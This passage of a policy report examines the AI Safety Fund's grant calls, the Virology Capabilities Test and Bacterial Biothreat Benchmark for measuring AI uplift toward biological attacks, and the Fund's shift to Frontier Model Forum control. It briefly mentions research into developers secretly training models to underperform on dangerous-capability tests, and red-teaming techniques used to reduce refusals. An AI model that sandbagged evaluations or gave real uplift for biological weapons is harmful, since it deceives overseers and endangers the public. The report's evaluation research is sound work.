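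The cybersecurity call came closest to addressing the problem. Representative participants and sensible comparison groups make an uplift study's results more likely to apply to real attacks, and the call listed hacking benchmarks under a heading that asked for "realistic" evaluations. Under the agents call, researchers would try to defeat watermarks before anyone relied on them.

The biosecurity call was weaker here, because Meridian asked for benchmarks in several areas without asking anyone to check whether high scores correlated with real ability. Meridian evidently knew that some experts had doubts, since its reading list includes "Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools", a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Meridian demanded more of unlearning methods, which had to withstand deliberate attempts to recover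 the deleted knowledge.

That winter another funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invited proposals until 1 April 2025 for grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Its call, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, required new benchmarks to have construct validity, meaning that scores should correspond to how well a model performs in the real world. A separate part of the programme was for research on evaluation itself. Applicants could study whether a developer can secretly train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test, how much a model's score improves with extra tools, or what standards uplift studies should follow.

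Applicants to the Fund could have proposed similar work, because all three calls welcomed other relevant topics, but the scoring gave them little reason to. Under the impact criterion, a new benchmark that developers could use immediately looks better than a finding that an existing benchmark predicts very little, even if that finding would do more to prevent a bad decision.

New tests were a reasonable priority for agents, where Meridian had few established methods to build on. The case for new tests was weaker in biology. Coefficient Giving noted in its call that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two categories of LAB-Bench. Once models score as well as experts, another set of questions is a poor measure of what a beginner could do with their help.

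*Five Things* describes a later proposal by Jasper Götting of SecureBio for connecting the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would record in detail how people use AI during an expensive uplift study, find the points where it helped or misled them, and check whether benchmark questions on the same points show the same pattern. If they do, testers could use those questions as a cheap substitute for a full study whenever a new model appears. The analysis could probably be done within a year and for no more than $600,000 if someone else had paid for the uplift study.

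## Two biology benchmarks from the first round

The Forum has described two first-round projects, both of which test the information AI models can provide about microbes. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model's answers to practical questions are correct. Nemesys Insights' Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) measures how much a model's answers would help someone plan an attack.

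### Practical questions about viruses

The VCT measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses, such as working out why an experiment failed. Its questions come with original photographs and micrographs (pictures taken through a microscope), according to the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 post about both benchmarks, *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The questions cover methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by Reflection AI, an American developer that used a revised version of the test.

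Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that the questions cover problems that matter in practice and have answers that people shouldn't be able to find online. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up by doing the work and rarely write down.

In an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than its two main alternatives. One is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that often remind them of a science quiz. The other is LAB-Bench, which includes a group of questions where the model must find errors inserted into published protocols, but anyone who wanted to misuse such a protocol could look up the correct version.

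Each VCT question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 33% (0.8⁵) of questions with five statements.

| Chance of judging one statement correctly | Passes with 4 statements | Passes with 5 statements | Passes with 10 statements |
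| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% | 35% |

The main advantage of this rule over ordinary multiple choice is that guessing is nearly useless. The rule is also defensible because one wrong step can ruin an experiment. But it makes scores look low and moderate differences in knowledge look large, which matters for the comparison with human experts.

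### Virologists and models on the same questions

The virologists who took the test answered questions in their own declared areas of expertise and could use the internet. They scored 22.1% on average, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, according to TIME's *New Lab Partner*.

Those averages aren't quite comparable, because the experts answered different selections of questions, and some selections may have been harder than others. In a fairer comparison, which matched o3 with each expert on that expert's own questions, o3 beat 94% of the experts, according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

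This is a strong result, but the gap in knowledge between the model and the virologists is smaller than the gap in scores, so it would be misleading to call the model "twice as good as a virologist". If every question had five statements and errors were independent, the virologists' score of 22.1% would mean getting about 74% of the statements right, and the model's 43.8% would mean about 85%. Both percentages would be lower if errors cluster, which they probably do, since someone who misunderstands the problem will misjudge several statements at once.

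Models reached this level quickly. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. On the VCT questions that need no images, the best score more than quadrupled over that period.

Developers also adopted the test quickly, which served the fund's aim of having outside research feed into companies' safety work. When Ho and Berg looked at eight companies' reports on their latest models in June 2025, months after SecureBio finished its work, the VCT was already one of the three most common public benchmarks in the biology sections. Models had largely saturated the other two, LAB-Bench and WMDP.

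How the companies used the scores is less clear. Anthropic put stricter protections in place for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. But it had run ten kinds of biological evaluation on that model, so no single benchmark can explain the decision. Developers also don't all treat a high score as a sign of high risk. Reflection AI rated its Beam model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", although Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts on the VCT.

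### Does the test still separate models in 2026?

SecureBio released a revised version in July 2026 with 279 questions, 43 fewer than the original. Reflection AI ran 13 open models three times each on the 107 questions that need no images. Experts had scored 21.1% on the same 107 questions.

| Open model | Score on the text-only questions |
| --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5% |
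| Beam | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5% |

The best of these models still fails more than two-fifths of the questions, so the test can still measure improvement. But it doesn't separate the leaders well. First and sixth place are 5.9 percentage points apart, or about six questions out of 107, and GLM-5.2 leads Inkling 1T by one question. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of up to about 5 points, so a different set of 107 similar questions could easily have moved it that far. Comparing models on identical questions removes some of this noise, but probably not enough to rank these six with confidence. The 172 questions with images might separate them better.

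Reflection AI did not include the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which generally outperform open ones. Its scores also aren't directly comparable with o3's 43.8%, because the questions have changed and the image questions are missing.

The test has lost most of its use for checking whether a model has passed expert level, because six models that anyone can download score more than twice as high as virologists. Developers could still use it to check whether they have removed virology knowledge from a model, since the score should then fall.

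### Breaking an attack into questions

Gary Ackerman of Nemesys Insights and colleagues there and at Frontier Design Group developed the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark because they thought tests like WMDP, which are long lists of unconnected questions, could make a dangerous model look safe. A model might answer only a quarter of the questions correctly, but those answers could add up to fairly complete instructions for one step of making a weapon. Despite its low score, the model could greatly help someone stuck on that step.

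They also complained that existing tests concentrated on sophisticated threats, although a small extremist group is more likely than a capable state to attempt an attack and has more to gain from basic help. They added that much of what an attacker has to work out, such as how to avoid the police, isn't biology.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) divide the threat into nine categories, which run from the decision to use a biological weapon, through acquiring and producing bacteria, to delivery and avoiding detection. The categories are divided into 27 elements, and the elements into 117 tasks. Ten biosecurity specialists, with backgrounds that included the FBI and Johns Hopkins University, commented on a draft of the categories and elements and then proposed the tasks. The team told them to choose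 tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years.

Each task has a set of queries, which are questions an attacker might want to answer. For example, one task is to identify weapons that suit a group's goals and abilities, and one of its queries is which weapons of mass destruction terrorist groups have favoured in the past. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no biological training wrote 2,991 queries. The team included non-specialists, such as graduate students, to imitate attackers who don't know the technical terms. At least three people worked on each task.

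The team then removed duplicates, unclear queries, and queries that people could easily answer without AI. It also set aside questions about terrorism in general, such as how to communicate secretly, for use in other tests. That left 1,361 queries, and the largest categories were acquisition (279) and production (268).

A query still has to be turned into a prompt before it can be given to a chatbot. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe collecting more than 7,000 candidate prompts from three sources: people writing them online, red-teaming, and existing benchmarks. They planned for the red-teaming participants, who would have different levels of skill, to play attackers in simulated scenarios.

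After removing duplicates and poor prompts, the team kept 1,010, about one in seven. The most important filter removed prompts that someone could easily answer with ordinary search tools. A prompt passed this filter if the information might not be on the web, if the question needed analysis beyond simple searches, if finding everything would take a long time, or if searching gave a wrong answer.

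The benchmark's claim to measure uplift depends on this filter. If people can't easily answer a prompt with a search engine but a model can answer it, the team infers that the model gives an attacker something extra. This method is much cheaper than an uplift study because it doesn't require recruiting a comparison group for each new model. But the inference assumes that the searchers were about as persistent as a real attacker and that search engines haven't improved since.

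### The pilot: a B+ for a model that rarely refused

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) piloted the benchmark on an open model they describe as comparable to leading commercial ones. They withheld its name because it rarely refused requests. They had no version without safeguards, so they tested the model as deployed, which fits the Fund's rule for first-round projects.

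The team wanted as many answers as possible to rate, so it used techniques that make refusals less likely. The model refused 8.1% of the prompts. Ackerman and colleagues call this rate very low and expect a safe model to refuse most of the set even when these techniques are used. The 8.1% figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would refuse an ordinary user.

Fifteen experts in microbiology, biodefence or covert operations then rated about 200 to 400 answers each. They scored accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety, and how likely a user would be to accept the answer. "Hazard" would be a clearer name for the safety scale, because a 10 means that an answer would very probably harm society.

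The team counted how many answers reached 6 out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and hazard, and how many reached 8. The threshold of 6 is for cautious users of the benchmark, and 8 is for more tolerant ones.

| What experts rated | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Either hazard, or accuracy and completeness together | 47.6% | 14.3% |
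| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model was usually right but often left out details that an attacker would need. Ackerman and colleagues treat the last two rows as upper and lower limits on the risk. At the cautious threshold, the range is very wide, from 10% to about 48%. They converted the results into school grades, with worse grades for more dangerous answers. On accuracy alone, the model got an F, because correct answers to dangerous questions count against it. Its overall grade was B+ at the cautious threshold and A- at the tolerant one, and they concluded that it posed a relatively low biosecurity risk.

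They also calculated one combined score for each answer, with adjustments for novelty, likely acceptance and refusals. The published formula multiplies five times the hazard rating by half the product of accuracy and completeness. This can't be right, because an answer with average ratings would score about 300, while the reported average is about 33 and the danger thresholds are 55 and 70. The team almost certainly added the two terms instead, which would give the same answer about 35 before adjustments and produce a scale from 0 to 100. A perfectly accurate and complete answer with no hazard would then score 50, just below the cautious threshold of 55, which seems sensible.

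The paper's breakdown by category also conflicts with its overall result. It puts the "either" measure between 76% and 94% at the cautious threshold in all nine categories, but the overall figure is 47.6%, and an overall figure can't be lower than that of every category. The breakdown probably counted answers that were merely accurate. The overall figure is consistent with the other overall results, so the grades should stand. The paper also reports 942 pairs of prompts and answers for rating, but 124 answers passed the cautious threshold on the combined score, and if those were 10.1% of the total, there were about 1,230 answers. Some prompts may have had two answers, since the team merged two batches that used different bacteria.

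A more serious gap is that Ackerman and colleagues report the pilot's results only for the nine categories and the four reasons for keeping a prompt, not for the 117 tasks. They built the benchmark to find models that do badly overall but give thorough help with a single task. Without results for each task, readers can't tell whether the 124 most worrying answers are scattered across the whole threat or concentrated on two or three tasks, which would be a very different finding. The team presumably has the data to check, because each prompt belongs to a task.

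*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a paper about misuse of AI agents in biology, makes a related criticism. It calls the framework an important step, but one organised mainly around tasks, with no explicit scale for how misuse escalates and no model of the whole life cycle of misuse. The life-cycle objection seems unfair, since the framework runs from the first decision to delivery. The escalation objection is stronger, because the overall percentages treat each answer separately, while a real attacker would use one answer to work out the next question.

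### What came out after the information hazard review

The three B3 papers appeared in December 2025, though the Frontier Model Forum's annual report from that month still listed the papers and the dataset as forthcoming.

The public version of the framework paper names all nine categories but describes only the first five in detail, from the initial decision to production. After the review, the team withheld the details of the other four: weaponisation, delivery, attack enhancement and avoiding detection. People with a record of AI safety work can ask for the full scheme. The ordered list of 117 tasks is available only to vetted users, since it could serve as a plan for an attack.

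The pilot paper explains the rating scales, thresholds and method of analysis, but it doesn't list the 124 prompts that drew the most dangerous answers. It refers readers to a separate implementation guide for the instructions. Outsiders can therefore criticise the method but can't repeat the pilot without the team's help. That is a reasonable trade-off for this subject, although it makes errors like the one in the formula harder for others to resolve.

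The VCT carries less of this risk, and outside researchers could already get it by June 2025.

### Correct answers and dangerous answers

The two benchmarks can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse every question about making weapons, without removing any of its knowledge. The VCT score might barely change, because the questions resemble ordinary research problems and the model would still answer them. On B3, the refusals would lower the combined risk score. A developer would therefore learn more from the VCT about what the model could do without its safeguards, and more from B3 about what the public could get from it.

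| | Virology Capabilities Test | Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Practical problems in virus research | All stages of an attack with bacteria |
| Size | 322 questions in 2025, 279 in the 2026 version | 1,010 prompts |
| Form of answer | Select every correct statement | Free text |
| Grading | Automatic, right or wrong | Experts rate each answer on five scales |
| Comparison with people | Virologists' scores in their own fields | A search-engine check when choosing the prompts |

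The two benchmarks also differ in how much work they require from experts. Reflection AI could score 13 models on the VCT three times over, more than 4,000 answers, without a biologist reading any of them. The B3 pilot needed 15 experts and between 3,000 and 6,000 sets of ratings for a single model. At that rate, 13 models would take at least 39,000 sets. Ackerman and colleagues say B3 takes far fewer resources than red-teaming, which is probably true, but it still takes too much expert time to run on every new version of every model.

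The experts also disagreed in some of their ratings. The team discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer, which changed the results by less than 2%. The discarded ratings might still have been worth examining, because one expert in a narrow field may notice a danger that the others miss.

According to the pilot paper, models can't be trained on B3 because the correct answers aren't online. That is an advantage over multiple-choice tests, but developers would lose it by following the paper's advice, which is to use the 124 most dangerous prompts to retrain the model and to rerun the benchmark before each release to see whether the grade has changed. A model that has learned to refuse those particular prompts will get a better grade even if it still answers similar ones. To avoid this, the developer would need to keep some prompts out of training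 and grade the model only on those.

Nemesys had already applied a similar method for a developer. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes an exploratory test in which the firm gave Amazon's model 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each answer for accuracy, completeness and safety without knowing its source. The model refused 17% of the prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer. Nemesys concluded that the model often showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's danger threshold for biological threats. The report doesn't present this test as a run of B3, so it is evidence of demand for the approach, but not evidence that developers use the benchmark the Fund paid for.

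### Do written answers predict laboratory success?

The main objection to both benchmarks is that making a biological weapon is physical work. People can read a correct explanation of why their cells keep dying and still fail to keep the cells alive. They also need to get a laboratory, equipment and materials without anyone noticing.

Some evidence supports the objection. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) points out that GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of the WMDP questions correctly, while in earlier studies a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone. High scores on that benchmark therefore didn't guarantee real help. But WMDP mostly tests textbook knowledge, and the models in those studies were much weaker than today's, so the finding is weaker evidence against a harder test of practical problems.

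Ho and Berg agree that written tests miss somatic tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire only with their hands, and that the evaluations they examined covered access to laboratories marginally at best. They reply that virologists don't seem to regard hand skills as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and that some tacit knowledge can be put into words. For example, a chatbot can tell a beginner what a healthy culture looks like. Many people also already have access to a laboratory.

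Their most useful point is that a low VCT score is stronger evidence of low risk than a high score is of high risk. A model that does badly on practical questions probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not help a beginner, because many other things can go wrong. The test could therefore support a fairly firm conclusion when the best models scored far below virologists, but it supports only a weak one now that models have surpassed them.

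Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-wrote the VCT, told TIME that the results made him a "little nervous", because almost anyone could now consult an AI virology expert that wouldn't judge them. This concern applies even if AI can't turn a complete novice into a virologist, since someone with a biology degree and a stalled experiment may need only an explanation of what went wrong.

Ackerman and colleagues, the B3 team, point out that as far as they know, nobody involved in the framework has planned or carried out a biological attack. They had to reason from past cases, and a real attacker might think of something they didn't. They say benchmarks aren't enough on their own and that developers should combine them with red-teaming. They also acknowledge that B3 covers only bacteria and doesn't test models working with automated laboratories or specialised biological design tools.

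Neither reply establishes whether good written answers lead to success in the laboratory. Finding out requires people to do the laboratory work, which is why the Forum and Sentinel Bio paid for a trial with novices.

### Sharing the credit

The Forum credits the VCT to SecureBio's AI and biology team, but Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* also lists researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. The Forum hasn't said how large SecureBio's grant was, but an average first-round grant would have covered most of the test's estimated cost.

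Frontier Design Group deserves some of the credit for B3, along with Nemesys, because its staff are co-authors and the two companies hold the copyright jointly. Neither the framework paper nor the pilot paper names a funder, so the evidence for the Fund's connection comes from the Forum's own statements. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but someone who read only the two papers wouldn't know that AI companies had helped to pay for the work.

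## Who controlled the money, before and after the 2025 change of administrator

Until the middle of 2025, AI companies helped to pay for the Fund and a separate non-profit ran it. Then the non-profit closed and the Forum took over. The Forum, which is governed by the companies that make the models, now decides who gets paid to test them.

### How Meridian ran the Fund

Donors paid the Meridian Institute or its affiliate Meridian Prime, which pooled the money. Meridian invited researchers or published calls for proposals, evaluated the proposals and awarded the grants. Because the money was pooled, no recipient depended on one particular company, and a company that disliked a project couldn't simply stop paying for it.

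An advisory committee supported Meridian. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, from October 2023, says the committee would consist of independent outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. Company employees were therefore meant to have some part in the Fund from the start. The announcement doesn't give the number of company seats or explain whether members would score proposals or only comment on them. Neither Meridian nor the Forum appears to have published the members' names. The committee's only other known task, which the Forum mentioned in April 2024, was to advise on further ways to share the funded work.

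Meridian was a consultancy that worked on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health, and many of its staff were experts in resolving conflicts. It probably needed other people's judgement on questions such as whether a new method of removing knowledge from a model was likely to work, so their advice would have carried more weight than with a specialist administrator. Its launch notice, which the grant-listing website Granted AI copied, describes a partnership with the Forum that would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies.

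Still, Meridian had no direct stake in the results. It didn't sell AI models, so it would have lost nothing if a test showed that a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. The main pressure on it was financial. It presumably wanted the donors to renew their support, and by 2025 it badly needed money.

### What Meridian promised applicants

In all three open calls, the AI Safety Fund supported its claim to be "independent of its funders" with a conflict-of-interest policy and a promise that the funders' critics could still win grants.

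The promise to critics covers an applicant's opinions, so a researcher who had publicly called OpenAI reckless could apply. But the calls for proposals don't guarantee that the same researcher could publish an embarrassing result without a funder seeing it first. That would depend on whether the grant agreement let anyone comment on a draft, delay publication or end a grant early.

Meridian posted a template of the agreement on the Fund's website in November 2024. The calls link to the template without summarising its terms. The Forum made the awards a year later and could have changed those terms. It hasn't published the agreements the recipients signed.

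It is also unclear from the calls whether the conflict-of-interest policy applied to the advisory committee, where the most obvious conflicts would arise. For example, the committee member best qualified to advise Meridian on a proposal to attack the safeguards of Google's Gemini might work for Google. Many funders would make that person leave the discussion. Meridian may have had such a rule, but nothing in the calls confirms it.

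### Tracing the donations

The contributions of two of the eight donors are public. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) lists $1 million to the Meridian Institute for the Fund. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the tax filing of its non-profit parent, lists $1 million to Meridian Prime, also for the Fund.

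Together these gifts make up between a sixth and a fifth of the Fund, depending on whether it totaled $12 million or $10 million. Public accounts of the Fund give no amounts for the other six donors. American companies don't generally have to publish their donations, and OpenAI's donation is public only because a non-profit made it.

The philanthropists may have supplied most of the Fund, though people usually describe it as the AI companies' money. If Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each gave the same amount as OpenAI's non-profit, the companies supplied only $4 million in total. This is a guess, since the companies may have given different amounts, and OpenAI may have given more in another year or through another part of the company.

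The Fund was also a small part of what OpenAI's non-profit spent on outside research. In the same year, the non-profit gave about $4.9 million to 13 universities and research organisations through its own "Superalignment" grants, named after OpenAI's programme on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. This was almost five times what it gave Meridian to distribute.

None of the money seems to have passed through the Forum in the Fund's first year. The Forum's tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, lists no grants paid and no contributions received. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in membership dues and about $1,000 in other income. It ended the year with total assets of about $1 million, far too little to have been holding the Fund. Meridian Prime had revenue of $13.1 million in its 2024 filing, according to Impala, a website that profiles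 non-profits. This is weak evidence that Meridian Prime held the Fund's money, because the profile is AI-written and Meridian Prime had other projects.

Meridian Prime was a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, which must serve the public. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations and other business leagues, which may promote their members' common interests. Money donated for charitable research normally has to stay devoted to a charitable purpose when it moves to another organisation, so the Forum probably can't spend what is left on its own running costs. But the Forum hasn't explained whether it now holds the money itself or only directs how it is used while another charity holds it.

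The Forum's tax filing for July 2025 to June 2026 should show whether it paid the second round of grants from its own accounts. If it did, the filing will list grants of up to $5.2 million, depending on how the Forum counts instalments. The Forum signed its first filing more than seven months after the financial year ended, so this one may not appear until 2027.

### Meridian runs out of money

Meridian, which was 28 years old, announced on 12 May 2025 that it would close. The Meridian Institute (2025) blamed a decline in upcoming work and the funding environment for American non-profits. Its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said that recent policy changes had worsened its already difficult finances. Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff and finish winding down by the end of September.

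The Frontier Model Forum later dated the announcement to June 2025, but Meridian's own notice is the better source. The two organisations may have arranged the transfer in June, though neither has published a timeline.

Meridian's account gives no sign that the AI companies forced it out. It was shutting down all its work, most of which was unrelated to AI. The change could still leave the companies with more control, even if they had not planned it.

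Meridian's closure left open who should run the Fund next. Meridian said it was exploring transfers of its projects to other institutions and would find new sponsors for the organisations whose money it managed. Another charity could have taken on the Fund in the same way. Neither Meridian nor the Forum has said whether either of them approached one, or whether the philanthropic donors had to agree to the choice of a new administrator.

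There were practical reasons to choose the Forum. More than 100 proposals were waiting for a decision, Meridian had about four months left, and the Forum already knew the Fund and its donors. A new charity would have had to learn the field and would probably have charged a fee. Part of the money was already spent, so a long search may not have seemed worthwhile.

The Fund's independence was also easy to lose because it depended almost entirely on Meridian. The Fund appears to have been a programme inside Meridian, with no board or legal existence of its own. An independent board could have hired the Forum to do the paperwork and still made the grant decisions itself.

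### Six companies, six directors

According to the Frontier Model Forum's first tax filing, each voting member may appoint one director. Every director listed in the Forum's December 2025 annual report works for a member company.

| Company | Director | Position | Donor to the Fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of global AI and machine learning, Amazon Web Services | No |
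| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs | Yes |
| Google | Owen Larter | Head of frontier policy and public affairs, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI policy and governance | No |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy | Yes |

Amazon and Meta have seats but aren't donors. The four philanthropic donors have no seats, and they can't join the Forum because they don't develop or deploy frontier models. These donors may have kept some rights under their original gift agreements, which aren't public.

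Most of the directors work on policy or public affairs, which is normal for an industry body. But part of their job is to protect their employer's standing with governments and the public, and a test that shows a model helping with a cyberattack could make that harder.

The directors may leave the choice of grants to the Forum's professional staff and do no more than approve a budget. But the board oversees the staff, and the companies' dues pay staff salaries. The Forum's revenue in its first two financial years is consistent with dues of $500,000 per company, with four members for most of the first year and six in the second.

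In its first tax filing, the Forum counted four of its five directors as independent. On that form, independence depends mainly on whether a director receives money from the non-profit itself, so employees of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could all qualify as independent. The fifth director appears to have been Meserole, who didn't qualify because the Forum paid him.

The Forum has a conflict-of-interest policy for its own board. Directors sign a statement every year, and some disclose financial interests and family relationships. Such a policy can reveal that a director's spouse owns a company applying for a grant, but it is much less useful when all the directors have the same conflict and everyone already knows about it.

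Rivalry between the companies may help a little. Six competitors are unlikely to agree to protect one of them from an embarrassing test, and some might welcome it. But they share an interest in avoiding results that would support expensive regulation of all of them.

An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the Fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". In the August 2026 version, the Forum says it manages the Fund directly. It still describes the research as independent, but it doesn't mention an advisory committee, a conflict-of-interest policy or the promise to critics.

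### Are close ties to developers an advantage?

The AI Safety Fund presented the change as an improvement. In a notice on its home page, it said the Forum offered "unique value through its close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could match research spending to new safety priorities. Further down the page, the Fund still described itself as independently administered by Meridian.

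The argument has some merit, because the Forum is well placed to get outside testers the access and information they often lack. Its staff can ask six companies which evaluations they would use, which might save a research team from spending a year on a benchmark nobody wants. The staff could also ask a company to lend a grant recipient a version of its model that has no safeguards.

The Forum might also help when a grant recipient discovers something dangerous. In March 2025 its member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. If a recipient found a way past the safeguards of several companies' models, the Forum could presumably warn those companies quickly. But the agreement is between the companies, and the Forum hasn't said whether the Fund's recipients can use it.

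The companies could provide all of these benefits without governing the grant-maker. They could give access to researchers whom someone else had chosen, and they were already meant to advise Meridian through the committee. The benefits are therefore a good reason to keep the Forum involved, but a weak reason to let it make the final decision. The Forum also hasn't published an example of a recipient who got better access because of the change.

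### Drug trials and car exhaust

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when companies pay for research on their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence network Cochrane, examined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

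Lundh and colleagues couldn't explain the difference by the usual measures of study quality. The sponsored studies were no worse on most of them and did better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). So bias can come from choices that an ordinary quality check doesn't cover, such as the comparison drug, its dose, or whether to publish at all.

This evidence doesn't apply directly to the Fund. A drug company often designs the trial, holds the data and helps write the paper, whereas the Fund pays outside teams that propose their own projects. Its money also comes from several companies and philanthropists, so a recipient who tests one company's model isn't working only for that company.

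A favourable result is also harder to define in AI than in drug research, where a company wants its drug to work. An AI company might prefer a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, because a high one could force it to add safeguards, but it might also like a high score as proof that its model is the most capable. Developers adopted the Virology Capabilities Test despite the alarming headlines it produced.

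The most relevant risk is probably that the Forum favours its members through its choice of questions. It could pay only for honest, careful work, but fund benchmarks that members find useful and leave out studies of whether members follow their own safety policies. A reader who checked each paper would not notice the bias, because every published result would be correct.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston is an example of how an industry can help pay for research without choosing it. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry set it up in 1980 to study the effects of air pollution, and each typically provides about half of its core funding. One committee of outside scientists selects and oversees the studies. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the finished work, and the institute publishes the results with the reviewers' commentary.

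The arrangement has continued even though it produced a result unwelcome to industry. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and industry groups disputed them. The institute commissioned a team under Daniel Krewski to reanalyse the data, partly with carmakers' money. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, which strengthened the case for stricter limits on pollution.

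| | Fund under Meridian | Fund under the Forum | Health Effects Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of money | AI companies and philanthropists | The same donors | The motor industry and the American government |
| Governing board | Meridian's own | Directors appointed by member companies | People from science and public policy |
| Who selects projects | Meridian, with advice from a mixed committee | The Forum, with unnamed reviewers | A committee of outside scientists |
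| Who reviews the results | Other researchers, under each applicant's plan | The same, for grants under the 2024 calls | A separate review committee |

The Fund couldn't have afforded all of this. A permanent institute with two scientific committees makes sense for decades of research, but the Fund has made 23 grants and has perhaps $1 million to $3 million left, before administrative costs. The selection committee would be the cheapest part to copy. Five outside experts could each read a shortlist of 30 proposals in a few days. The Forum could publish their names and follow their ranking unless it gave a reason for departing from it.

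The institute also has a government agency as a counterweight, which the Fund has never had. The Fund's philanthropic donors could have played that role if they had had board seats.

### What evidence of influence would look like

There is no public evidence that a company has changed one of the Fund's awards or results, and some of the awards suggest that companies have not interfered. SecureBio won a second grant from the Forum after its virology test had drawn attention to how well the companies' models could answer virology questions. The second round also includes projects that could easily embarrass the Forum's members, such as a University of Illinois study of the cybersecurity risks of AI agents.

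Those signs are fairly weak, because the public can see only the winners. The list could look the same even if the Frontier Model Forum had turned down the ten most threatening proposals. The Forum attributes the selection to a "rigorous review process", but it hasn't named the reviewers or said whether any of them worked for its members.

Comparing the Fund's projects statistically with other projects won't help much either, because the Fund makes too few grants. Suppose its grants produced a bias as large as the one Lundh and colleagues found in medicine, so that 64% of its projects reported results that the companies liked, compared with 50% of similar projects with other funding. A researcher would need about 210 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Fund made 23 grants in its first two years or so, and at that pace it would take almost two decades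 to fund 210 projects.

Documents would be much more useful, and the change of administrator may have created an unusually good test. Applicants sent in their last proposals by 31 January 2025, 14 weeks before Meridian announced its closure. If Meridian's evaluators had already ranked the proposals, someone could compare their ranking with the Forum's awards. Close agreement would be good evidence that the change made little difference to the second round. It would be a serious warning sign if the Forum had skipped several highly ranked proposals critical of its members, although it might have had other reasons, such as cost. Neither organisation has said how far the review had got by May.

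The signed grant agreements would show whether the Forum or its members can see results before publication. A short preview may be reasonable, since a company may need time to fix a vulnerability before it becomes public. A right to block publication would be much harder to defend. Recipients could also say whether anyone had asked them to change a paper, though a small organisation hoping for another grant has a reason to keep quiet.

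The second round is limited evidence of the Forum's own priorities, because Meridian had written the calls before the handover. The Forum will have more choice over the remaining money, which it plans to spend on narrow projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security research. It hasn't said who will decide which bottlenecks are urgent, or whether it will hold another open competition. As of August 2026, its page on the Fund listed no grants beyond the first two rounds.

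## The second round of grants and how long the money took

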